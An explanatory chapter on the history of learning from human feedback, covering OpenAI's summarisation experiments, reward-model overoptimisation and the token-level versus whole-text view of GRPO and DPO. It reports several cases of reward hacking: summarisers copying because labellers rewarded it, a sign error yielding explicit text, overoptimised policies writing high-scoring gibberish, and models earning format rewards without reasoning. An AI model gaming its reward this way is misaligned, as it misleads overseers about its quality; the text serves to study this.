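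The reward for melodies came from rules. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) used the penalty to learn from people's reactions in open-ended conversation. People's chats with more than 40 dialogue models on a website had produced 14,232 pairs of a user's message and a model's reply. The researchers computed rewards from these conversations instead of asking people which replies they preferred. They measured how positive the user's words were, how long the user stayed and how much they typed, how often they typed "ha", and how similar in meaning the messages and replies were. They also rewarded the model for asking questions.

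At each step, the model chose one of 20,000 words. The state was the whole conversation so far, and the user's answer was added to it after the model finished a reply. The model learned only from stored conversations and couldn't try new replies during training, so it could overestimate the value of a reply nobody had tried and never discover the error. The KL penalty reduced this risk by keeping the model close to replies that people write.

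Ninety crowdworkers then talked to the new models and rated them on scales from 1 to 7. The model trained without the penalty had learned to ask a question in every turn and to use the maximum of 30 tokens, with sentences such as "where did you say to me?" Adding the penalty made the model write more normally and become noticeably cheerful. Fluency rose from 2.36 to 3.24 and quality from 1.87 to 2.38. Models with the penalty had significantly higher total ratings than those without.

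All these ratings are low, and Jaques and colleagues report in a footnote that people did not rate the trained models higher than the model they started from. The trained models did draw more positive reactions from users, which was what the reward measured. The experiment is good evidence that the penalty prevents damage, but not that these rewards improved the conversations. The researchers concluded that the rewards covered only part of what makes a good conversation.

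They also compared models trained on a single reward each. The model trained on users' positive and negative sentiment scored 15.4 out of 35 across five scales, and the one trained on users' upvotes and downvotes scored 13.0. The researchers attributed the difference to how rarely people voted, and argued that reactions are a more practical source of feedback than deliberate judgements. Ziegler and colleagues instead paid people to make deliberate judgements.

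### Mood and description from 5,000 choices

A fairly small number of human choices was enough to train the model for the style tasks. The table shows the share of 1,024 book passages for which at least two of three labellers preferred the output of a model trained on 5,000 choices. All of these choices were between texts generated by the starting model.

| Compared with | Positive mood | Vivid description |
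|---|---|---|
| The starting model | 88% | 86% |
| A model trained on an automatic measure of positive reviews | 77% | – |
| A model trained on 20,000 choices | 48% | 47% |
| A model trained on 5,000 choices, with new ones collected during training | 50% | 48% |

The second row is the best evidence that asking people was worthwhile. An existing classifier could tell positive product reviews from negative ones and would have scored each text for free. But a positive review isn't the same as a happy turn in a story, and labellers clearly preferred the model trained on human choices to one trained on the classifier's scores. Collecting four times as many choices hardly improved the results, probably because a pretrained model already distinguishes cheerful sentences from gloomy ones and only has to learn which kind to write.

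The task was also easy. The continuations were no longer than 24 tokens, and a labeller could judge their mood at a glance.

### Summaries that copied

Summaries took 60,000 choices, and the researchers collected new ones throughout the training. Here too, labellers liked the results.

| Share of texts for which labellers preferred the new model to | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without further training | 96% | 91% |
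| GPT-2 trained on reference summaries | 97% | 80% |
| GPT-2 trained on references, then on 60,000 choices | 80% | 74% |
| The reference summaries themselves | 96% | 84% |
| The first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

In the last two rows, the model apparently beat human writers by a wide margin but lost to a program that copies the first three sentences of the text. These results suggest that it had not learned to summarise well. Ziegler and colleagues examined the summaries and found that the model mostly copied. It took 71% of its sentences word for word from the Reddit posts and 98% from the news articles, although nothing in its design favoured copying.

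The model copied selectively. It began its summary with the article's first three words for 78% of all news articles, but for only 1.4% of those that opened with an uninformative label such as "Winner:". It may not have learned to skip such openings from the human choices, since GPT-2 also skipped them before it was trained on those choices.

One advantage of copying is that a sentence taken from an article is usually true. The researchers checked 30 news summaries and 30 Reddit summaries from each model for statements that the source didn't support. The copying model was accurate in 29 of the news summaries and 26 of the Reddit summaries, compared with 19 and 8 for the model trained on reference summaries, which often swapped names or merged sentences wrongly. The researchers had instructed labellers to reject summaries with information that wasn't in the text, but gave them no rule against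 copying. When GPT-2 happened to copy early in training, its summary was accurate and people chose it, so training reinforced copying.

Labellers also rejected the human summaries. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), an article for general readers by the same team, reports that the team found those summaries accurate and better at capturing the overall message. It attributes the rejections to labellers wanting to work fast and following the rule "if the summary copies, then select it". Checking whether a sentence occurs in the article is much quicker than checking whether a paraphrase is right.

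If so, the model learned what the labellers rewarded, as designed, but this was not what the researchers wanted. The preference rates couldn't reveal the problem because the labellers who judged the final models came from the same workforse as those who had trained them. Ziegler and colleagues warned of this risk. ROUGE scores were a useful hint in this case. On both datasets, the copying model scored lower than the model trained on references, and the model trained on references and then on human choices scored higher than both. But Böhm and colleagues had seen readers prefer summaries with lower ROUGE scores and had good reason to trust the readers, so a disagreement between ROUGE and human judgment doesn't by itself show which is wrong.

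Low agreement made poor labelling hard to detect. Two of the researchers picked the same best text out of four about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random picks. Labellers agreed with each other, and with the researchers, only around 40% of the time. Some disagreement was unavoidable, since each of four summaries may have a different fault and people weigh faults differently. Ziegler and colleagues suggested asking people to describe what is wrong with a summary or to correct it, because two people who disagree about the worst fault may still agree that each has found a real one.

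### A reversed sign and a new way to collect data

One failure came from a coding error. While revising the program, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, so text people disliked earned a high reward. That would usually lead to gibberish, but the same error also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. With both signs reversed, the model still had to write normal English. A continuation with a score of −2.0 and a log ratio of 5 would in effect have earned 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5.

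Labellers had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text. The model was supposed to learn a positive mood, but it soon wrote only such text, even when the opening was innocent. The KL penalty kept the text fluent but did not prevent it from becoming harmful. The researchers were asleep and found out only after training had finished. They proposed giving every labeller a way to stop the training, like the cord that lets any worker halt a Toyota assembly line.

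The other practical problem was that training constantly needed new choices from labellers. Labellers preferred summaries from a model trained on choices collected throughout training to those from a model trained only on early choices, 64% of the time for Reddit posts and 65% for news. This evidence is weaker than it looks because results varied a lot between training runs. On Reddit posts, for instance, labellers preferred summaries from a model trained on 30,000 choices to those from the one trained on 60,000.

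Collecting choices this way also caused other problems. Labels had to come back within about half an hour, which left little time to check them, and the reward model might already have trained on a careless labeller's answers before the system identified that person. An error in any part of the software stopped the whole process. Ziegler and colleagues considered the quality of the data the main limit on their results and planned to work in large batches instead. They would collect choices, train the reward model, train the policy while the reward model stayed fixed, and then repeat the process with choices between the new policy's texts.

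## What did OpenAI's summarisation experiments of 2020 and 2021 show?

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, carried out the plan that Ziegler and colleagues had made at OpenAI a year earlier. They collected human choices in large batches, used bigger models and worked much more closely with their labellers. A year later, some of the same researchers applied the method to whole books, which are too long to expect a labeller to read one for every judgement.

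### Reddit posts and three stages

The 2020 team used Reddit posts instead of news articles, because a system can summarise news fairly well by copying the opening sentences. The posts came from TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"), a collection of about three million posts, each summarised by its author. The team removed duplicates, kept only forums that a general reader can follow, and limited posts to 512 tokens and summaries to between 24 and 48 tokens. This left 123,169 posts, about two thirds of them about relationships.

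The researchers began with models like GPT-3, OpenAI's successor to GPT-2, and trained them on the authors' summaries by maximum likelihood. They then went through three stages:

1. **Comparisons.** Various systems summarise a post, and a labeller picks the better of two summaries.
2. **Reward model.** A copy of the supervised model learns to score summaries from these choices, much as in 2019.
3. **Policy.** PPO trains the supervised model to write summaries with high scores, again with a KL penalty.

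They repeated these stages as the project went on. The first reward model learned from 10,790 comparisons and the last from 64,832. More than 8,000 of the later comparisons were between two summaries from the same policy, which had already been trained with reinforcement learning. The reward model therefore also learned from the policy's recent output, whereas Böhm and colleagues had trained theirs once, on other systems' summaries. The researchers admit that they had no systematic plan for choosing which systems to compare.

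Labellers now chose between two texts instead of four. Before reading the post, they wrote down what they took each summary to mean, because a summary that seems clear to someone who has read the post can be ambiguous to someone who hasn't. They then read the post and marked their preference on a nine-point confidence scale, although the loss used only which summary they preferred.

The policy generated text one token at a time, as in the token-level view, and received the reward model's score at the end. In 2019 the policy and the critic had shared a network, so updates to the critic early in training could damage the policy's ability to write. Stiennon and colleagues gave the critic its own network, initialised from the reward model's parameters. This led to higher rewards but took more memory.

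They trained policies of 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. Each policy wrote a million summaries during training.

### Teaching the labellers

The labellers of 2019 had rewarded copying. This time, OpenAI hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour, so they gained nothing by rushing. New labellers practised on examples that the researchers had already judged and explained. They could ask questions in a shared chat room and sometimes discussed disagreements by video call. The researchers kept checking the labellers' work and dismissed the worst performers.

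On pairs of summaries from the smaller supervised model, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%). Both figures are much higher than the roughly 40% agreement in 2019, but chance agreement is also higher with two options (50%) than with the four used in 2019 (25%).

Agreement also depended on how different the summaries were. It ranged from about 65% for the weakest labellers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the best labellers on the easiest. Over the whole training set, labellers agreed with each other 72% of the time. Taking the majority choice of three labellers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team usually collected only one judgement per pair to cover more pairs. Removing the less confident judgements, or those of less reliable labellers, didn't improve the reward model.

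### How often did people prefer the new summaries?

The main test compared each system's summary with the one by the post's author. Labellers also rated the summaries from 1 to 7.

| System | Preferred to the author's summary | Perfect overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback, 6.7 billion parameters | 70% | 45% |
| Human feedback, 1.3 billion | 61% | – |
| Supervised, 13 billion | 43% | – |
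| Supervised, 6.7 billion | – | 20% |
| The authors' own summaries | – | 23% |

The smaller feedback model did better than a supervised model ten times its size. The comparison is indirect, since labellers judged both against the authors' summaries, but the gap of 18 percentage points is large. The summaries improved most in how much of the important information they contained.

Part of the gain came from length. Labellers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the policies learned to write close to the 48-token limit. To correct for this, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts people's choices from which systems wrote the two summaries and from the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths. Setting this logarithm to zero gives the predicted result for summaries of equal length, and lowers the larger model's score from 70% to about 65%. Length explained about a third of its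 lead over the supervised model of the same size.

The new model's summaries copied slightly less from the posts than the supervised model's did, so copying doesn't explain why people clearly preferred them either. About 46% of the word pairs in its summaries appeared in the post in the same order, compared with 49% for the supervised model. Its ROUGE scores were also slightly lower.

However, the summaries people wrote of their own Reddit posts are a weak standard. Reddit users write them quickly for one another, and fewer than a quarter received a perfect rating. OpenAI concluded that its models had probably not reached human level, because a careful writer could have produced better reference summaries.

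### News articles without further training

The researchers then had the same models summarise CNN and Daily Mail articles. Their pretraining data included news, but all the comparisons and reinforcement learning had used Reddit posts. The table gives average ratings on a scale of 1 to 7.

| Summary | Trained to summarise | Average length in characters | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three sentences of the article | – | 475 | 6.23 |
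| T5, a Google model with 11 billion parameters | News | 316 | 5.92 |
| Reference summary | – | 314 | 5.54 |
| Supervised, 6.7 billion | News | 300 | 5.40 |
| Human feedback, 6.7 billion | Reddit posts | 175 | 5.25 |
| Pretrained only, 6.7 billion | – | 142 | 4.60 |
| Supervised, 6.7 billion | Reddit posts | 127 | 4.41 |

The feedback model's news summaries were nearly as good as those of a supervised model trained on news, though little more than half as long. A supervised model trained to imitate Reddit summaries did slightly worse on news than a model with no summarisation training. The reward model, like the feedback model, transferred to news. It agreed with labellers on 66.5% of pairs of news summaries, about as often as labellers agreed with each other (66.9%).

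According to OpenAI, the feedback model's news summaries would be rated higher than the reference summaries after correcting for length. This correction is less reliable than the one for Reddit posts because the model's news summaries were rarely as long as the references, so it has to assume that ratings would keep rising at lengths the model seldom produced.

As in 2019, labellers preferred an article's first three sentences to its reference summary. The team examined 143 articles and found 20 for which labellers had rated these sentences at least three points above the reference. In 13 of the 20, the reference left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that wasn't in the article. The references were "highlights" that the websites had written for readers who had already seen the headline, which the dataset omits. The labellers' preference was therefore mostly reasonable, and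 the references were poorly suited to training or testing a summariser.

### What had the reward model learned?

Stiennon and colleagues tested their reward models on pairs of summaries constructed so that one was better than the other. The table shows how often each model scored the better summary higher.

| Better version | Worse version | 1.3 billion | 6.7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A normal summary | The same with people's roles swapped | 93.1% | 97.4% |
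| The post's title | The title of a random post | 97.4% | 98.5% |
| The post's title | The same title twice | 84.6% | 58.4% |
| The author's summary of an embarrassing story | The same with "What should I do?" added | 34.3% | 74.5% |

The reward models could distinguish who had done what to whom. But the smaller model usually scored a summary higher if it included a pointless request for advice, probably because most posts in the collection ask for advice. The larger one was poor at penalising repetition. Both also favoured longer summaries. When people improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the shorter version 76% of the time, but the larger reward model did so only 63% of the time.

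Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. At that rate, going from 8,000 comparisons to 64,000, which is three doublings, would raise accuracy by only about 3.3 points.

### Pushing the reward model too far

A reward model with such faults can still be useful if the policy rarely produces texts that expose them. But reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards any text that scores highly, including texts that score highly by mistake. To find out how far the training could go, the researchers trained several policies against an earlier reward model with 1.3 billion parameters, varying the weight of the KL penalty, β. A β of 0.10 led to a KL divergence of 3.8 from the supervised model, 0.07 to 9.4 and 0.05 to 19.0. The most extreme policy reached about 250. In a 48-token summary,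 a log ratio of 250 means that the trained policy gives each token, on average, about 180 times the probability that the supervised model gives it.

Labellers compared these policies' summaries with the post authors' own. The further the policies moved from the supervised model, the more the reward model predicted people would like their summaries. Labellers' actual preference rose at first, but then lagged behind the prediction and eventually fell, so that higher predicted scores went with worse summaries. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

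One post was by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics. The extreme policy's summary of it included the words "dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" Its summaries of quite different posts used the same misspellings, described something as "negatively effecting" progress, and mostly ended in a plea for help. They still conveyed roughly what each post was about. The reward model scored this style highly, but people disliked it.

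A reward model's accuracy on ordinary summaries therefore doesn't measure how safely a policy can train against it. People had compared texts from a fairly narrow range, so the model's errors outside that range had gone uncorrected. ROUGE, which isn't learned, has a similar problem. When the researchers sampled many summaries and kept the one with the best score, quality stopped improving sooner with ROUGE than with the reward model, and at a much lower level.

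Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect more finely by using a large "gold" reward model in place of people. Smaller reward models learned from its choices, and the researchers trained policies against the smaller ones while tracking the gold score. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the formula

R(d) = d(a − b log d),

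where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants found by fitting the formula to the results. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, for example, the score peaks at 1.8 when d is about 4.5, which is a KL divergence of 20. At a divergence of about 150, it is back where it started, and further training makes the texts worse than before.

They also worked out why random error alone can't explain the fall. Suppose true quality has a variance of 4 across texts, and the reward model adds an independent error with a variance of 1, both normally distributed. The true quality of a text that scores 5 points above the mean is then expected to be 5 × 4/(4 + 1) = 4 points above the mean. Some of the apparent gain is error, but a higher score still means a better text on average. For quality to fall as the score rises, the errors must follow a different pattern, such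 as growing larger in texts unlike those that people compared.

Larger reward models and more comparisons improved the gold score, but the reward models learned hardly anything from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A KL penalty had only the same effect as stopping training earlier, since policies trained with and without it had about the same gold score at the same divergence. Gao, Schulman and Hilton cautioned that this finding may depend on the training settings, and their gold model was only a substitute for human judgement.

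*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements to measure quality. Dropping the reward model therefore doesn't prevent overoptimisation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still treats the 2022 study as the closest earlier measurement, although that study found no clear law for the effect of the number of comparisons.

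### Summaries of summaries

A labeller can read a Reddit post in a minute or two. Reading a book took OpenAI's labellers more than 12 hours on average, and writing a summary took another hour. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, divided the work so that people only had to judge short pieces:

1. A program cuts the book into passages of about 600 tokens, around 200 for a typical book.
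2. The model summarises each passage in at most 128 tokens.
3. The program joins 10 to 13 of these summaries, and the model summarises them in at most 192 tokens.
4. The model summarises groups of the new summaries in the same way, in at most 384 tokens each, until one summary of the whole book remains.

The same model did all the steps. It received each passage together with as many summaries of the earlier passages as fitted into its context window of 2,048 tokens, so its input included some of what had already happened.

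Labellers wrote example summaries and compared pairs of the model's summaries, judging each only against the text the model had received, which was a passage from the book or, at higher levels, a set of summaries. The training otherwise followed the 2020 method, with GPT-3 models of 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. Each example or comparison took less than a fiftieth of the time needed to read and summarise a whole book, so the time spent on about 100,000 of them would have produced at most 2,000 book summaries.

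### Shorter trajectories and local rewards

The division also changed the reinforcement learning problem. Suppose the summaries of a book were one long trajectory with a single score at the end. With 200 passages, 20 summaries at the next level, three above them and one at the top, all of maximum length, the model would pick

200 × 128 + 20 × 192 + 3 × 384 + 384 = 30,976

tokens before it received any reward. If the final summary confused two characters, the score wouldn't show which of about 31,000 actions had caused the mistake.

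Wu and colleagues instead treated each summary as a separate trajectory with its own score, and passed no reward between summaries. A trajectory therefore contained at most 384 actions, and a low score changed the probabilities only of tokens in the summary that received it. By deciding where each task began and ended, the researchers had done much of the credit assignment in advance.

A model could also avoid long trajectories by reading the whole book and writing only the final summary. But the prompt would be about 120,000 tokens, far beyond the context window, and only someone who knew the book could judge the result. Wu and colleagues also expected the model to struggle to learn which parts of such a long text mattered for the summary.

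Local rewards have a drawback, because the value of a sentence can depend on other parts of the book. In a detective story, a detail in chapter two may identify the murderer in chapter thirty. A summary of chapter two that omits the detail can still receive a high score, and no later reward corrects the omission. In one passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, a character is asked for her hand. The chapter makes clear that this means a dance, but the model was given only the passage and wrote "her hand in marriage".

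A mistake of this kind becomes part of the input at the next level. Since labellers judged a summary only against its input, a faithful summary of a wrong statement could earn a good score. Summaries also lose information at each level. If each of four levels has a 0.8 probability of keeping an important fact, the fact has a probability of 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, of reaching the final summary.

The levels also affected each other during training. Whenever the model changed, its summaries changed too, so the higher levels received inputs unlike those they had trained on. The team therefore trained first on the opening passages of books, then on those passages and the summary that joined them, and only later on all levels. Labellers agreed with each other less when the input summaries were incoherent, so human judgements were least reliable at the top level, where the model's summaries most needed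 improvement.

### How good were the summaries of books?

For the final test, Wu and colleagues used 40 popular books from 2020, which were too new to be in the training data. Two labellers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. They agreed nearly 80% of the time on which of two model summaries was better.

More than 5% of the best model's summaries received a rating of 6, and more than 15% received a 5. Human summaries sometimes received these ratings too, but the model's summaries were much worse on average. The 175-billion-parameter models trained on comparisons clearly outperformed the one trained only on examples, but the advantage was smaller with 6 billion parameters.

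Many summaries read like lists of events. The most common complaint was that the model confused characters and blamed or credited the wrong person. It also missed the main point of some books. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned that he had been president. The model struggled with flashbacks. It also struggled with themes that build up slowly, such as growing resentment between two people, because each sign of them was too minor to be included in the summary of its chapter. The six nonfiction books were all among the 11 with the highest average ratings.

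Training on whole books didn't help. A model trained only on the opening passages and their joint summary did about as well, and the last model trained at all levels was noticeably worse than the one before. The researchers suspected poor inputs and noisy judgements at the higher levels, but they couldn't rule out a software error. They had also noticed that reinforcement learning made the model's writing less varied. At one stage, its summaries tended to begin by saying that a character "reflects", so they started each new round of reinforcement learning from a supervised model instead of the previous policy.

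### Were comparisons worth their cost?

Reinforcement learning for the larger 2020 model took about 320 GPU-days, the equivalent of 320 graphics processors running for a day, and the comparisons took thousands of hours of labellers' time. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged that they hadn't tested spending the same money on having labellers write good summaries for supervised training. Their supervised models had learned from whatever summaries Reddit users had written, so the 2020 results can't show how much of the advantage came from comparisons and how much from careful human work of any kind.

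The book project ran that test on single passages with a 6-billion-parameter model. Training on 5,000 written summaries and 5,000 comparisons worked about as well as training on 10,000 written summaries, but 10,000 of each worked significantly better than 20,000 written summaries. Labellers took about 1.8 minutes per comparison when they compared three summaries of the same passage, and 6.5 minutes to write a summary. At these rates, 10,000 comparisons take 300 hours and 10,000 written summaries take almost 1,100. This is the best evidence from these experiments that comparisons were worth collecting once the model could write a passable summary.

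In the same project, a reward model trained to predict ratings was about as accurate as one trained on comparisons, so the evidence doesn't favour comparisons over ratings.

### One kind of task and one group of judges

All these experiments involved summarising English text. Stiennon and colleagues expected the method to work wherever people can compare outputs, including dialogue and translation, but they tested it only on posts and news. Labellers can check a summary's claims against the source text, but open questions often have no such source.

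OpenAI also supplied the models, the labellers and the standard of quality. Many of the labellers from 2020 worked on the book project too. Outside OpenAI, *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) reproduced the Reddit experiment with Pythia, a family of openly available models, and again found that results changed with model size. The main result therefore probably didn't depend on anything peculiar to OpenAI's models or software, but other readers might have made different choices from the labellers.

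The labellers had learned to judge summaries as the researchers did, and people from the same group supplied the training comparisons and evaluated the final summaries. High agreement therefore shows that they applied OpenAI's standard consistently, but not that Reddit users or newspaper readers share it. Among 21 labellers who answered a voluntary survey, 45% were American and 30% Filipino. Stiennon and colleagues thought it reasonable for researchers to define a good summary, but not to define good behaviour in tasks on which people disagree more deeply. For such tasks, they recommended that the groups affected by a model help define the standard and work as labellers.

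## Is writing a text a series of decisions or a single choice?

When OpenAI trained its summarisers, the reward model scored whole summaries, but PPO adjusted the policy token by token. Rafailov and colleagues call this a contradiction, because OpenAI treated a summary as a single choice when learning the reward and as a series of choices when training the policy. Neither description is wrong, and for a single answer with a score at the end, both lead to the same average update. They differ in how they divide the credit among the tokens.

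### One context, one action, one reward

The whole-text view treats writing as a contextual bandit, in which the prompt is the context, the complete text is the action, and one reward follows. *CPGD* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training language models to reason, defines both this view and the token-level one. In the whole-text view, the state is the prompt alone and the episode ends after one step, so transitions don't need to be defined as long as the model gives only one answer.

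Kreutzer and colleagues already used this description for translation in 2017, calling it a "one-state" Markov decision process (MDP). Their system still produced one word at a time, since treating the whole text as one action does not change how the model writes it.

### Why the average update is the same

Suppose that choosing a token always adds it to the text, the only reward comes at the end, and the discount factor is 1. Each text then has the same probability and total reward whether we treat writing it as a series of decisions or as a single choice, so the objective, the average score, is also the same.

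The gradients take a little more work. In the whole-text view, the update for a sampled text y is

(R − b) × ∇log p(y | x) = Σ (R − b) ∇log π(yₜ | sₜ),

where R is the score, b is the average score for the prompt and sₜ is the prompt plus the tokens before position t. Every token gets the same factor, R − b. In the token-level view, each token gets its own advantage:

Σ (Q(sₜ, yₜ) − V(sₜ)) ∇log π(yₜ | sₜ).

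Q(sₜ, yₜ) is the average final score of texts that begin with this prefix and this token, and V(sₜ) is the average for the prefix alone. Two changes turn the first formula into the second, and neither affects the average:

1. Replace R with Q. The final score varies around Q because of the tokens that come later, and over many samples this variation cancels out.
2. Subtract V(sₜ) instead of b. Both numbers are fixed before the model picks the token, so either can serve as the baseline.

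Because the transitions are certain, Q(sₜ, yₜ) is the value of the next prefix. A token's advantage is therefore the change in expected score when the model adds it. Over a whole text, these changes add up to R − V(x), the final score minus the average score for the prompt. This is the same factor as in the whole-text view.

### The same sample with different credit

A two-token example shows where the two views differ. A model first writes A or B with equal probability, then writes c, which scores 1, or d, which scores 0. It writes c with probability 0.8 after A and 0.2 after B. The average score is therefore 0.5 at the start, 0.8 after A and 0.2 after B.

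| Text | Probability | Score | Whole-text factor, both tokens | Token-level factor, first token | Token-level factor, second token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A c | 0.4 | 1 | +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| A d | 0.1 | 0 | −0.5 | +0.3 | −0.8 |
| B c | 0.1 | 1 | +0.5 | −0.3 | +0.8 |
| B d | 0.4 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.2 |

Suppose the model writes "B c". In the whole-text view, both tokens get +0.5, so the update makes B more likely, although B usually leads to a bad ending. In the token-level view, B gets 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 and c gets 1 − 0.2 = +0.8. These also add up to +0.5, but c gets the credit for the good ending.

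The error in the whole-text view averages out over many samples. Texts that begin with B end in c one time in five, so the average factor for B is 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.3, the same as in the token-level view.

The noise is different, however. With the whole-text factors, the change in A's raw score (before multiplying by the step size) is +0.25 in 80% of samples and −0.25, the wrong direction, in the other 20%, for an average of +0.15. With the token-level factors, the change is +0.15 every time.

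The token-level factors are noisier for the last token. The standard deviation of the change to c's raw score doubles there from 0.12 to 0.24, because the rarer ending now gets a factor of 0.8 instead of 0.5. With only two tokens, the gain and the loss roughly cancel. In a longer text, the token-level factors are usually less noisy overall. If a hundred tokens affect the score, the whole-text factor for each of them includes the random variation from all hundred, while a token's advantage depends only on its own effect.

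All of this assumes the values 0.8 and 0.2 are known. A real system has to estimate them, and a bad estimate can do more harm than good.

Whether a text is treated as one choice or many also matters for limits on the size of an update. If each of 100 tokens becomes 1% more likely, the whole text becomes about 2.7 times as likely. A limit of 1.2 times would not affect any single token, but it would stop the change to the whole text long before it reached 2.7. Liu and colleagues derived their method with a limit on the whole answer but applied it to each token in practice.

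### Reinforcement learning in name only?

The question became more pressing with training on automatically checked answers. For a math problem, a program compares the model's final answer with the correct one and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. This requires neither human ratings nor a reward model, whose errors the language model could learn to exploit. The Chinese company DeepSeek made this kind of training prominent in January 2025 with its reasoning model R1, which it trained using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO).

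GRPO has no critic. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and each answer gets the advantage

A = (r − group average) / group standard deviation,

where r is its reward. If one of four answers is correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the correct answer gets 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, and the method divides the answer's total contribution by its length. GRPO also uses PPO's clip and a KL penalty.

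An automatic check doesn't prevent every kind of exploitation. When Liu and colleagues trained a model on math problems without clipping the probability ratios, some versions ended up producing trivial outputs that earned the reward for correct formatting but contained no reasoning. Clipping prevented this even though it affected only about 1% of the ratios.

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, argue that this training is hardly reinforcement learning. They object to two assumptions: that a state is just the sequence of actions so far, and that a single reward arrives at the end, which the algorithm spreads evenly over the tokens. Under these assumptions, they write, the MDP is "degenerate", because each token only adds to the one text the model chooses instead of moving the model through an environment.

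They then simplify GRPO step by step:

1. Remove the KL penalty, which other researchers had found to have little effect.
2. Assume that the probability ratios stay within the clip's limits.
3. Move the advantage outside the sum over tokens, since it is the same for every token in an answer.
4. Separate the correct answers from the wrong ones. Each kind has one advantage per problem, positive for correct answers and negative for wrong ones.

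The remaining update raises the likelihood of correct answers and lowers that of wrong ones. Samineni and colleagues call this filtered iterative supervised fine-tuning. In each round, the model writes answers, a program sorts them, and likelihood training follows. This simplified method differs from GRPO only in that it weights correct and wrong answers equally. GRPO gives correct answers more weight on problems the model usually fails, and wrong answers more weight on problems it usually solves.

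The researchers compared the methods on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and on Countdown, a puzzle where the goal is to combine three or four numbers to reach a target. The table gives the percentage of test problems that two small Qwen models solved.

| Training | GSM8K, 0.5 billion parameters | Countdown, 0.5 billion | GSM8K, 1.5 billion | Countdown, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
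| None | 0.07 | 0.05 | 22.67 | 0.09 |
| GRPO | 55.87 | 37.73 | 78.24 | 71.43 |
| Correct answers only | 51.71 | 44.01 | 74.98 | 53.57 |
| Wrong answers only | 55.27 | 0.00 | 76.04 | 0.00 |
| Correct and wrong answers | 55.72 | 37.86 | 76.37 | 65.89 |

Training on both kinds of answer came close to GRPO in three of the four columns, and also on GSM8K with two larger models. With Qwen3-8B, for example, it reached 91.5%, compared with 92.1% for GRPO and 91.8% for PPO.

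These results support the claim that the methods perform similarly, but less strongly than the close scores suggest. DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, a model built for mathematics, scored 0.07% on GSM8K before training and 82.4% after GRPO. That gain probably came largely from learning the required answer format, which any of these methods can teach. The gaps were wider on harder tasks. GRPO led by 5.5 points on Countdown with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model, trained on GSM8K and tested on the harder MATH-500 set, scored 49.4% with the simplified method but only 34.0% with GRPO, which was below its 40.8% before training. The tables give no margins of error, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

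### What comes from the process and what from the even credit

Samineni and colleagues are right that the form of the MDP lets one redescribe the problem as a bandit, but this doesn't make every token equally responsible for the score. A robot's complete route through a maze can also be treated as a single choice if its moves always succeed and the only reward is at the exit. The route would still contain good and bad turns, and it would help to know which turn was the mistake. The example with A and B also fits their description of the states and the reward, yet its two prefixes have values of 0.8 and 0.2.

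The even credit comes from GRPO. PPO with a working critic can give each token a different advantage in exactly the same MDP.

The similarity to supervised training doesn't depend on text either. If the reward is 1 or 0 and every action gets the same factor, the policy gradient is always likelihood training on samples sorted into successes and failures, even for a robot whose wheels slip. Unlike in ordinary supervised training, the model writes its own examples and also learns from its failures. Samineni and colleagues themselves attribute the method's value to this sampling and filtering, so the dispute is partly about what to call the method.

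Samineni and colleagues also use their argument to explain why models trained with GRPO often write longer and longer answers, which DeepSeek had interpreted as a sign of better reasoning. They point to the way GRPO divides an answer's advantage equally among its tokens. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58, each token's share is −0.0058 in an answer of 100 tokens but −0.00058 in one of 1,000, so long wrong answers get a weaker correction per token. Among correct answers, short ones get the larger boost per token.

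In their Countdown experiment, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's correct answers became only slightly longer during training. Its wrong answers first became shorter and then much longer, both with GRPO and with the simplified method that included wrong answers. When the model trained on correct answers only, its wrong answers stayed about as short as its correct ones. This is good evidence for a length bias in a small model on one puzzle, but it can't show how much of the growth in R1's answers had the same cause.

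However, the bias comes from GRPO's division by text length, not from either view. In both views, the gradient for a text is a sum over its tokens, with no such division. A variant called Dr. GRPO removes the division but keeps the same states and actions, and still gives every token in a text equal credit.

### Token credit from whole-text comparisons

The strongest theoretical link between the two views comes from a method that researchers first derived as a bandit. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), from 2023, trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It starts from the formula for the best policy π under a KL penalty of weight β. Solving this for the reward, with π₀ as the starting model, gives

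r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

The last term cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula then contains only the probabilities from the two models, so training can adjust π directly to fit people's choices.

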